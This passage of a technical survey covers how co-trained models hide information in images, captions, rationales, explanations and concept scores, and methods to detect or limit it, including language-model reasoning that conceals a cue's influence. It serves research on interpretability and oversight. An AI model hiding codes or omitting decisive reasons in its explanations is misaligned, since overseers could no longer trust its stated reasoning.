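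HifaFace, a face editor from 2021, passes the fine detail of the input photograph directly to the generator. The generator no longer has to reproduce wrinkles and moles from a compressed description, and the edited face can show them. This puts more information in the visible output, which suits face editing because the input and output can show the same kinds of detail. It would not help with street maps, which conventionally omit roof texture. For maps, the extra information has to be supplied separately, and the photograph can no longer be rebuilt from the map alone.

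### Asking for less

The simplest way to reduce the information the output must carry is to drop the round trip that starts from the richer images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *StegoGAN* that some earlier systems did this. The generator is then not rewarded for hiding a photograph's details in a map, but the remaining round trip alone has to link the two kinds of image.

Developers can also keep both round trips and give them less weight. Bashkirova and colleagues cut the cycle weights from 10 and 10 to 1 and 2 when they added a second defence, the "guess discriminator", which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and tries to pick out the fake. Together, these changes brought the palette-test score on maps down to 7.5, lower than noise did, though some of the improvement may come from the reduced weights. The model could still hide small details, such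 as road markings in the game scenes.

CUT, a contrastive translation model that Park and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the cycle loss with one that compares small patches of the input and output. The loss is low when each output patch resembles the input patch from the same place more than other input patches. Picking the right patch out of 256 takes at most 8 bits, whereas rebuilding every pixel of the patch may take thousands. A roof on the map can therefore match the same roof in the photograph without recording the roof's colour.

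A second kind of mismatch remains when the training maps carry printed place names. The discriminator learns to associate text with real maps, so a model that translates photographs into maps may add made-up text. Wu and colleagues call such content unmatchable because nothing in the photographs corresponds to it. In the opposite direction, a model that turns a map into a photograph and back has to preserve the names, and CycleGAN does this by hiding them in the photograph.

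StegoGAN handles both problems by routing the unmatchable content around the photograph:

1. The first part of the map-to-photograph generator converts the map into a grid of features. A small network gives each feature a score between 0 (matchable) and 1 (unmatchable).
2. The rest of the generator draws the photograph from the matchable features.
3. The system adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden code. The other generator rebuilds the map from this noisy photograph and the unmatchable features, which it receives separately.
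4. When that generator practises translating real photographs, it also receives unmatchable features from a real map, so it need not invent place names to satisfy the discriminator. In normal use it receives none, and it draws a map without names.

StegoGAN thus combines noise with a side channel. The demand on the photograph falls because the photograph no longer has to carry the names.

Wu and colleagues built three datasets whose training targets contain something the source images lack. The first pairs French aerial photographs with maps from the national mapping agency (PlanIGN), with 1,000 of each for training, and the maps include place names. The second uses Google maps with highways and satellite images without them. The third translates between two types of brain scan, with 800 of each for training. All the source scans are healthy, while 60 per cent of the target scans show tumours.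 The test images never contain this extra content, so the model must have invented any place name, highway or tumour that appears in a translation.

The comparison included the translators CycleGAN, CUT, GcGAN, DRIT and SRUNIT. GcGAN requires translations to stay consistent when the image is rotated or flipped, DRIT separates content from style, and SRUNIT encourages translations that stay stable under small changes to the input.

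| Model | PlanIGN: pixel error | PlanIGN: correct pixels (%) | Brain scans: pixel error | Brain scans: false tumour pixels per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.0 | 15.1 | 39.9 | 21.9 |
| CUT | 30.5 | 46.7 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| GcGAN | 32.7 | 54.5 | 41.7 | 24.7 |
| DRIT | 34.8 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 18.5 |
| SRUNIT | 32.3 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 15.1 |
| StegoGAN | 22.5 | 66.1 | 36.3 | 1.1 |

On the Google maps, StegoGAN drew no false highways even when 65 per cent of the training maps contained highways, while every other model drew more as that proportion rose. CUT produced nearly as many false tumour pixels as CycleGAN, even though it has no cycle loss to reward hidden codes. Its discriminator still rewards outputs that resemble the target images. These scores measure false content and accuracy, not how much hidden information remained in any model's images.

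StegoGAN limits the side channel with a penalty that keeps the number of unmatchable features small. When Wu and colleagues removed this penalty, the network could send everything through the side channel, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real maps rose from 77 to 271. If the penalty is too strong, the model's output again contains made-up content, so developers have to tune the penalty for each dataset.

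Unmatchable content is also hard to define. In the version of StegoGAN that produced the most accurate French maps, only about a quarter of the area marked as unmatchable was text. The rest included rivers and highways, whose appearance varies between images. A version that picked out text more precisely produced less accurate maps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, given enough detail, any two datasets could count as unmatchable.

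### Captions that must rebuild the image

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied cycle consistency to image captions. A captioning model describes an image, an image generator creates a new image from the description, and the caption scores well if the two images look alike. A picture contains far more information than a paragraph can convey, so this objective could again require more than an honest caption can carry.

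In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) used the score to rank captions. They collected captions from 11 models, rebuilt the image from each caption with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and measured its similarity to the original with DreamSim, a metric designed to match human judgement. They also ranked images generated from text, which brought the total to 866,000 ranked pairs. The raw scores agreed with human preferences on about 60 per cent of caption pairs. Sometimes a short caption scored higher than a fuller one because the image generator had made a mistake. Training a captioning model on the rankings raised its score on a benchmark of detailed captions from 26.5 to 30.6.

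*CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) used the similarity score directly as a reward. The captioning model wrote eight captions for each of about 83,000 photographs, and training made the ones that gave the best reconstructions more likely. The image generator stayed frozen. For the largest model trained, with 7 billion parameters, a language model could answer 76.4 per cent of questions about an image from the caption alone, up from 74.2 per cent. The same model's score for avoiding invented content rose from 3.85 to 4.02 out of 6.

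The choice of similarity measure made a large difference. In a smaller model, DreamSim raised the question-answering score from 69.7 to 72.1, but LPIPS, which is based more on visual structure, lowered it to 64.1. LPIPS also lowered the score for avoiding invented content from 3.63 to 3.49. Rewarding detail that words convey poorly may well produce worse captions, but hidden codes can't be told apart from omissions or ordinary errors using these scores.

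The main experiments in the two papers did not test the captions for hidden content. Krestenitis and colleagues came closest with a set of illustrations, for which they rebuilt images from captions using a generator that none of the compared methods had used in training. Their model's captions still gave the closest reconstructions, which suggests that much of the added information was not a private code, but they published no measurements for this comparison. A direct test would be to paraphrase the captions and check whether reconstructions get worse by more for the trained model than for the original one.

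There are reasons to expect less hiding here than in CycleGAN. The image generator does not learn alongside the captioning model, so any code would have to exploit quirks the generator already has. Krestenitis and colleagues also penalized large departures from the captioning model's original behaviour. Text also has less spare capacity than images. Bahng and colleagues limited captions to 77 tokens (words or word fragments), which can hold at most about 1,200 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

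Other caption rewards require less information than a full reconstruction. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) describes rewards for captions that let a system pick the source image out of a collection, which takes only about 10 bits for 1,000 images. *CapRL++* (2026) rewards a caption when a language model that cannot see the image can use it to answer multiple-choice questions, and adds a reward that balances length against informativeness. A question with four options requires at most 2 bits, so developers can keep the required information within what a caption can state in plain words.

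## Extracted rationales that give away the label

Stating whether a film review is positive or negative takes only one bit, whereas rebuilding an image takes thousands. But an explanation that can contain only a few words of the review may be unable to convey even that one bit honestly. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers found hidden codes in such explanations. Since 2025, others have trained language models on a related objective, which rewards an explanation when another model can use it to predict an answer.

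### Select, then predict

A select-then-predict model has two parts. The selector receives the whole input and marks a few words or pixels as the justification, or rationale. The predictor receives only the marked parts and predicts the label from them, which seems to guarantee that they are the reason for the prediction.

Training adjusts both parts together to maximize, on average,

log q(y | marked parts) − λ × (number of marked parts)

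where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and λ sets the price of each extra word. Nobody shows the selector which words are the right ones. It is an encoder, and the predictor is its co-trained decoder.

Suppose the selector classifies the whole review, then selects a full stop if the verdict is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor learns this rule and gives the right label whenever the selector has classified the review correctly. Nearly every review contains both punctuation marks, so neither is evidence about the film. A person reading the rationale sees only punctuation, because the selector has encoded the label as one bit in its choice of mark.

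Such codes can carry more than enough information to reveal the label. Choosing one word from a 100-word review can convey up to log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and choosing three can convey up to 17.3 bits.

When the evidence is spread over more words than the rationale can hold, a code may be the only way to reach the target accuracy. A review might contain nine remarks, each of which agrees with the overall verdict 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Following the majority gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, but a rationale that can hold only one remark supports 70 per cent accuracy if that remark is read at face value. With two equally likely verdicts, 90 per cent accuracy requires at least 0.53 bits of information about the verdict, and a single remark provides 0.12. The choice of which remark to show can convey up to 3.2 bits, which is more than the shortfall of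 about 0.41.

A code can also score better than an honest rationale that would fit, because the code uses fewer words and the objective penalizes each word. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for inputs that fully determine the label and have at least as many features (words or pixels) as there are possible labels. If the penalty grows with the number of marked features, the best joint solution marks at most one.

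### Punctuation and colour words

The punctuation code comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), which calls this kind of failure degeneration. The paper also reports signs of it in a trained model with a select-then-predict design from 2016. The model had to judge whether a reviewer liked a beer's appearance, and the researchers penalized rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20 per cent of the words.

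The selector tended to mark the colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", that begin most of the descriptions. Yu and colleagues infer that it had divided the colours into two groups, one for each verdict. The code did not work well on new reviews, where the model's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a classifier that received the full text.

To prevent degeneration, Yu and colleagues set three conditions for a good rationale. It must be sufficient to predict the label, compact, and comprehensive, which means that the unmarked words should not predict the label well. They enforced the last condition with a second predictor that receives only the unmarked words. The selector pays a penalty of

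max(L − L′ + h, 0)

where L is the loss of the main predictor, L′ is the loss of the second one, and h is the margin by which the second one should do worse. A selector that marks a full stop and leaves "pretty gross" unmarked now pays for it.

The researchers also tried an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words. This raised accuracy but made a code easier to learn. The table shows results on longer beer reviews with 10 per cent of the words marked. The last column gives the share of marked words that fall in sentences people labelled as about appearance. A classifier given the full text scored 87.6 per cent.

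| Model | Correct labels (%) | Marked words about appearance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| 2016 design with complement control | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| Introspective with complement control | 86.2 | 85.7 |

The words that the selector leaves out show the problem more directly. On reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, a predictor given only the words that the introspective selector had left out was right 85.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as the one given the rationale (87.0 per cent). Complement control reduced this predictor's accuracy to 73.6 per cent. On a task of classifying how two things in a sentence are related, with 19 possible labels, it reduced the accuracy of prediction from the left-out words from 56.6 to 29.1 per cent.

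Complement control cannot make the evidence fit into a rationale that is too small. Yu and colleagues also tested it on matching questions from a technical support forum, with 20 per cent of the words marked. The score for ranking relevant questions was 48.6 with the marked words and 48.4 with the unmarked ones. They suggest that the questions contained too many informative words for the selector to mark them all, though they also suspect that training stopped too early. They prove that a rationale meeting all three conditions minimizes the loss, but not that such a rationale exists.

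### Testing with a predictor that does not know the code

Jethani and colleagues found a much clearer code in images of handwritten digits. L2X, an earlier method that trains the selector and predictor together, classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly from a single pixel. One pixel's value cannot distinguish a 3 from an 8, but the choice among an image's 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

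Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained on images in which each pixel has a one-half chance of being hidden. Since the choice of pixels does not depend on the image, the predictor can learn only what the values of the visible pixels reveal about the digit. The researchers then give it the pixels the selector chose. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4 per cent, close to random guessing.

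A new predictor trained on the selector's own choices would not have worked as a test, because it could have learned the code from them. ROAR, an earlier evaluation method, has this weakness because it retrains a predictor on masked inputs. A new predictor is useful as a test only if its training data do not contain the code.

REAL-X, the team's training method, applies the same idea from the start. The predictor learns from random selections of pixels, and the selector learns to choose pixels that help this predictor. For comparison, the team built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization procedure but trains the predictor and selector together. INVASE is an earlier method that also trains them together.

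| Method | Correct digits, own predictor (%) | Correct digits, EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training caused most of the problem. On chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods scored 52 to 54 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X, little better than guessing, since about half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by how well they supported a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

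Jethani and colleagues describe a second way for a selection to mislead. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative input. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The blood test acts as a switch between the two images. A selector can mark the scan or the X-ray and leave out the switch, because the predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives. On three synthetic datasets with such a switch, the jointly trained methods marked it 24 to 62 per cent of the time, while REAL-X always did.

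### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give one definition that covers all these cases. A rationale tells the predictor which values the marked words have and also that the selector chose those words. It is encoding if the second fact adds information about the label:

P(label | marked words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | marked words)

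If the two probabilities are always equal, the marked words contain everything that the rationale reveals about the label.

By this definition, even a sensible-looking rationale can encode the label. In the review with nine remarks, a selector could count all nine and mark one that agrees with the majority. That remark reads like a reason for the verdict and will be right 90 per cent of the time, although a remark of this kind is normally right only 70 per cent of the time. The extra 20 points come from the eight remarks that the reader does not see.

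Puli and colleagues use a small example to compare methods of detecting encoding. The inputs a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label matches a 90 per cent of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90 per cent of the time when c is 0. The selector marks whichever of a and b the label depends on, but never c.

If the rationale can hold only one input, always marking a gives 70 per cent accuracy, because a is the right input half the time and useless otherwise. The figures are the same as for the nine remarks, so the objective again requires about 0.41 bits more than an honest rationale can carry. The encoding selector supplies this extra information and reaches 90 per cent accuracy.

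Several safeguards fail here. The two unmarked inputs carry no information about the label, so ROAR gives this selection its highest possible score, and the selection meets all three of Yu and colleagues' conditions. EVAL-X also ranks it above the honest choice. Its predictor assigns a 70 per cent probability to the label that a indicates, but that label is right 90 per cent of the time because the selector has picked the input that counts. Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score always goes to an honest selection, but in this example that selection contains two inputs, c and whichever of a and b counts.

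REAL-X trains its selector against an EVAL-X-style predictor, so a tight limit should lead it to encode as well, and Puli and colleagues found that it did. In their simulated data, an honest rationale needed two inputs, but REAL-X could select only one. It left out the switch, the input that determines which other input sets the label, in at least 80 per cent of cases. In an image task, a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and REAL-X could select only one of four patches. It left out the colour every time. Training the predictor separately stops the two parts from developing a private code, but the selector can still encode when the limit is too tight for an honest rationale.

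Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(choice; label | marked values)

The last term is the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the marked values are known. With a large enough α, every honest selection scores higher than every encoding one. On the image task, EVAL-X gave the selection without the colour patch −0.41 and an honest selection of one fixed patch −0.61. STRIPE-X, with α set to 20, reversed the order, giving the first −0.87 and the second −0.61. Both scores depend on probabilities that other models have to estimate, so a poor estimate can hide a code or suggest one that does not exist.

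The team also applied STRIPE-X to Meta's language model Llama 3. The model judged short texts that described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt asked for a few important words and told the model to include every word it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, Llama 3 chose the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, compared with −0.69 for guessing without any input. An objective that demands too much information does not explain the omission, because a rationale with both parts would have been short and nobody had trained the model to satisfy a predictor on this task.

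Jethani and colleagues warn that an explanation made of numbers, such as the weights of a simple formula, can encode the label, as selected words can. Numerical concept scores have a similar weakness.

### Explanations that state the answer

A free-text explanation, like the written reasons that some laws require for a decision, can use any words. It can therefore give a predictor the label openly, for example by stating that the answer is "exhaustion". The reader sees the answer too, so this is not a hidden channel. Free text can easily carry the label honestly, but a high prediction score is then weak evidence that the reasons are good.

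Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score to deal with this. They trained a simulator, a second language model that predicts the first model's answers. For each question, the gain from an explanation is 1 if the simulator is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is "leaking" if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. The score, LAS, is

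LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations state the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent, while the other ten lower it from 80 to 60 per cent. The plain average is a gain of 16 points, which comes from the explanations that state the answer. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it comes to zero.

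The adjustment made a large difference on a set of common-sense questions. When one model wrote its explanations after choosing its answers, the simulator predicted 92.3 per cent of those answers correctly. With explanations written by people, it was right 90.1 per cent of the time. Yet the model's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for people. About 85 per cent of the human explanations on this dataset also leaked, so leaking is not a fault in itself.

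Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator predict the answer, and penalised them when the simulator could predict it from the explanation alone. In one case leakage fell from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent, but only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant. Human ratings could not replace LAS, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

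LAS can miss hidden codes. The simulator learns from the model's own explanations, so it could learn a code that works only in combination with the question. The resulting gain would raise the score as if it came from useful content.

### Rewarding language models for predictable answers

The shortcut of stating the answer has returned in recent work on training language models to explain. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a "teacher" model both a problem and its solution and rewarded it for explanations that made the solution more probable to a "student" model. They point out that the teacher could satisfy this reward by repeating the solution, so they added a second term:

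reward = student's score for the solution − λ × divergence

The divergence is high when the teacher, which sees the solution, writes words to which the student, given only the problem, assigns low probability. Summed over the whole explanation, it is on average an upper bound on the information the explanation adds about the solution. Cetin and colleagues use the average over all the words plus a weighted term for the word with the highest divergence, which discourages the teacher from giving away the answer at a single point. Like other penalties on the amount of information, this one does not distinguish a helpful hint from a code.

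They then trained new students on the explanations. On three mathematics and science tests, a student with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for one trained on edited reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The students had to solve new problems without help, so a code for the old solutions would have helped little. When the two parts of the reward were out of balance, some teachers produced repetitive or overlong explanations.

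*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, a 2025 paper on AI tutors, uses a similar safeguard. Its tutor gets a reward when a student model can solve the problem after their conversation, and a separate score from other models for teaching quality. The researchers expect the tutor to give away many answers if teaching quality has no weight in the reward.

Another solution is to change what the explanation has to predict. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model's written reasoning when it helps a simulator predict the model's answer to a different question. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the second question omits the cue. Reasoning that only repeats the original answer does not reveal whether the cue changed it. Hase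 and Potts measure what the reasoning adds by comparing the simulator with one that sees only the original answer.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was trained on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A separate model, the simulator, used gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to detect cases in which a cue had changed the answer. It detected 12 per cent of these cases before the training and 87 per cent afterwards, when false alarms were below 3 per cent. In a typical example, the trained model wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion. The simulator worked from a prompt and did not train with gpt-oss-120b, so the two models are less likely to have developed a private code.

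The method worked less well when a cue counted against an answer. With a different model, a combined score for detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against one.

It also did little for more general questions. When another language model wrote the second question, for example by asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture or changing "most" to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Part of the reason may be that the objective requires more information than the reasoning can carry. With two possible answers, one bit is enough to convey what the model would have answered without the cue. In the general version, the model writes its reasoning without knowing which related question will follow, and covering twenty such questions with unrelated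 answers could require up to 20 bits. Hase and Potts found no improvement on a broad test of factual knowledge, where the answer to one question may reveal little about the answer to the next.

On two of the four datasets in the main experiment with general questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. When behaviour is more predictable, an explanation needs to contain less information. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also judges explanations by whether they help a simulator predict a model's behaviour, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This rule is crude, but one sentence describes it completely. A model that weighed many features of each request would need a much longer explanation to be equally predictable.

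## Concept scores that carry more than the concept

A rationale can reveal the label through which words it includes. Developers can remove that choice by fixing a list of concepts in advance and having the model score each one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One network, the concept predictor, turns a photograph of a bird into scores such as "wing colour red: 0.83". Another, the label predictor, names the species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores as reasons and correct any that are wrong, and the label predictor then gives a new answer.

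Some recent software built on language models has the same structure, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. The language model answers fixed questions about an input and gives a probability for each answer. A rule then turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

### When the concepts do not settle the label

The true concept values C contain I(Y;C) bits about the label Y, which is the honest capacity of the scores. The input X may contain a further I(Y;X|C) bits. If this quantity is zero, the list of concepts is complete. Otherwise, a model may need information that the concepts do not contain to match the accuracy of an unrestricted network.

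*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Three numbers are each positive or negative with equal chance, and the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. The model has concepts for only the first two numbers. Half the time these two have the same sign, which settles the label. Otherwise the label depends entirely on the third number. The two concepts therefore supply, on average, 0.5 of the label's 1 bit and allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. Perfect accuracy requires 0.5 bits more about the label than honest concept scores can carry.

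### What 0.83 can carry and 1 cannot

Suppose a photograph supports a probability of 0.82 that the wing is red. The concept predictor could report 0.83 for one species and 0.81 for another. A birdwatcher reads both as "probably red", but the label predictor can use the difference as one bit of information about the species. Under log loss, the small misreport raises the concept loss by about 0.0005 bits, while the label loss may fall by up to 1 bit. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can hold up to 6.7 bits, and a computer stores many more decimal places.

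*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example of leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these concepts cannot separate them. But a concept predictor can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, which lets the label predictor tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

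A model with soft concepts passes on probabilities, while one with hard concepts rounds them to 0 or 1, so 0.83 and 0.81 both become 1. A hard concept predictor can send a signal only by changing a whole answer, which a person can notice and which usually increases the concept loss far more than a small change in a probability would. Hard concepts can still carry extra information, because a long list of yes-no answers allows many patterns. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that answers irrelevant to the task can carry unintended information.

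### Joint, sequential and independent training

Joint training adjusts both networks at once to lower

label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets the weight on getting the concepts right. Corrections from the label loss pass back into the concept predictor, so the label predictor is a co-trained decoder and the two can settle on a code.

In sequential training, developers first train the concept predictor on concept labels alone, then freeze it and train the label predictor on its scores. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels, which are zeros and ones. It receives the scores only when the finished model runs, so it has no chance to learn a code. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that the label predictor must then work from uncertain scores unlike its training data.

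*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compared the three methods using one concept at a time. The jointly trained model made far fewer errors than a label predictor that received the true concept, so its score must have carried information beyond the concept. The other two models did about as well as that label predictor, so training the concepts first seemed to solve the problem.

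### Odd and even digits without fours or fives

Mahinpei and colleagues showed later that year that it did not. Their model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using scores for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no and honest scores could carry no information. They trained the concept predictor first and froze it, then trained a label predictor on its scores. The label predictor reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

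Nothing in the concept predictor's training rewarded it for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. But its score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", so two digits that are both clearly not a 4 can get different scores. The scores correlated with the images' position along their main direction of variation (−0.72 and −0.67), and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Sequential training removes the reward for encoding label information in the scores, but the label predictor can still learn to use any that is there.

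Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, defined by random planes that divided the images into two groups. With 100 such concepts, a model given yes-no values predicted the label correctly 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for a model given soft scores. They took the 78.3 per cent as a sign that yes-no values leak too. But those values correlate with the label, even though they mean nothing to a person, so only the extra 14 points have to come from the exact values of the soft scores.

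In the example with three numbers, joint training gave more than 90 per cent accuracy when λ was 0.1 or less, well above the honest limit of 75 per cent. Each of the two scores also helped to predict the sign of the missing number. Given one case where that number was positive and one where it was negative, a score ranked them correctly about 75 per cent of the time. The researchers added an unlabelled third score to hold the missing information, but it did not do so consistently. Even with all three concepts on the list, each score carried some information about the other two numbers, so leakage occurred even when the objective did not require more information than honest scores could carry.

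### A side channel and dependent concepts

Havasi and colleagues wanted hard models to match the accuracy of soft ones. They identified two disadvantages of hard models: the list of concepts may be incomplete, and the concept predictor scores each concept separately, so it cannot represent that an animal has either fur or scales but never both. A soft model's label predictor can learn to compensate for the separate scores, but a hard model's label predictor receives impossible combinations of concepts.

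To remedy separate scoring, they predicted the concepts in sequence, each from the input and the concepts already chosen. The model draws 200 complete sets of yes-no answers, predicts a label from each set and averages the results. The final prediction therefore reflects uncertainty about the concepts, even though each concept is passed on as a yes or no rather than a fractional score.

They tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, and on hospital records, where the label is a score that warns of a patient's decline. Both lists of concepts are complete. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model got every concept right, and the percentage in which it got the label right.

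| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: label | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 | 38.7 | 47.6 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

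The clearest sign of leakage is in the fourth row, where a low weight on concepts cut concept accuracy on birds to 0.1 per cent while label accuracy stayed high. That figure is less drastic than it looks, because independent errors on 6 per cent of the concepts would be enough to produce it. Havasi and colleagues also blame leakage for the lower concept accuracy of soft models generally, but the independently trained soft model cannot have learned to encode extra information in its concept scores, and it did no better than the other soft models. On the birds, the hard models trained for at least 150 epochs and the soft ones for 60, which may explain much of the gap.

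For incomplete lists, the researchers added a side channel of unnamed yes-no concepts, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds, which the model learns for itself. A user can include the side channel in a prediction or average it out. They also defined a completeness score,

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

which is 1 when the named concepts contain everything the input could reveal about the label. In the example with three numbers it is 0.5.

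When the researchers withheld some of the concepts, the hard model with its side channel matched the accuracy of the leaking soft model. Without the side channel, it matched an ordinary hard model. This suggests that the side channel carried the information the soft model had been leaking through its scores, though equal accuracy does not prove that the information was the same. Corrections to the named concepts still worked, but they helped less on birds when only one or two groups of concepts were available. Sun and colleagues object that such a channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct. Averaging out the channel avoids the interpretability problem but loses the extra accuracy.

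### Measuring the leak in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

where c stands for the hard concepts and ĉ for the predicted scores. It is the information that the scores add about the label y for someone who already knows the concepts. A model that hid the sign of the third number perfectly would leak 0.5 bits.

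Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts plus the scores, then subtracting the second loss from the first. On synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimate generally increased with the true leakage. It sometimes fell below zero, which true leakage cannot do, because an imperfectly trained classifier can do worse with the scores than without them.

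Parisini and colleagues proposed two other scores in 2025, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. As *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) restates them, concept-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)) / H(y))

for each concept i, and inter-concept leakage is

ICL = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)))

for each pair. CTL rises when a score reveals more about the label than the true concept would, and ICL rises when two scores share more information than the concepts do. In the example with three numbers, one true concept contains 0.19 bits about the label, so a score that gave the label away completely would have a CTL of 0.81.

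CTL and Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(y;ĉ|c), can give different results. If the concepts fully determine the label, I(y;ĉ|c) is zero even when the label predictor relies on a code. CTL can still detect the code because it checks one concept at a time. For the same reason, CTL may miss a code carried by the comparison between two scores, such as "fur" and "tail", if neither score reveals much alone. It also doesn't measure information that bypasses the named scores.

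*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied CTL to six types of model. Hard models had almost no leakage and soft models had more, especially on PartImageNet, a set of images with 158 classes but only 40 concepts. On PartImageNet, a predictor trained on the true concepts gets the class right about 12 per cent of the time. Hard models got it right 9 to 10 per cent of the time and soft models 71 to 75 per cent, though all of them got 98 or 99 per cent of the concepts right.

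These figures give a rough estimate of the excess. If the classes are equally common, naming one takes 7.3 bits. The best guess from the true concepts is right 12 per cent of the time. If no predictor can do better, at least log₂(1/0.12) = 3.1 bits remain unresolved, so the true concepts supply at most 4.2 bits. By the formula used for the twenty roofs, 75 per cent accuracy requires at least 4.7 bits. The soft scores therefore carried at least 0.4 bits more than the concepts, and probably much more, since both limits are loose.

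Researchers have also tried to penalize the extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information flows from the input into the concepts, and reports less leakage even after many concepts are removed. MCBM, from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), takes a similar approach, but as one of the soft models in Alshami and colleagues' comparison, it still reached 72 per cent on PartImageNet. At the settings they used, the penalty still let extra information through.

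Low leakage does not guarantee that a score describes what is in the picture. Alshami and colleagues also gave bird models synthetic images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. All the models, including the hard ones, recognized the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time. They may have learned to recognize the species and output the concepts that usually go with it.

### Honest doubt and human corrections

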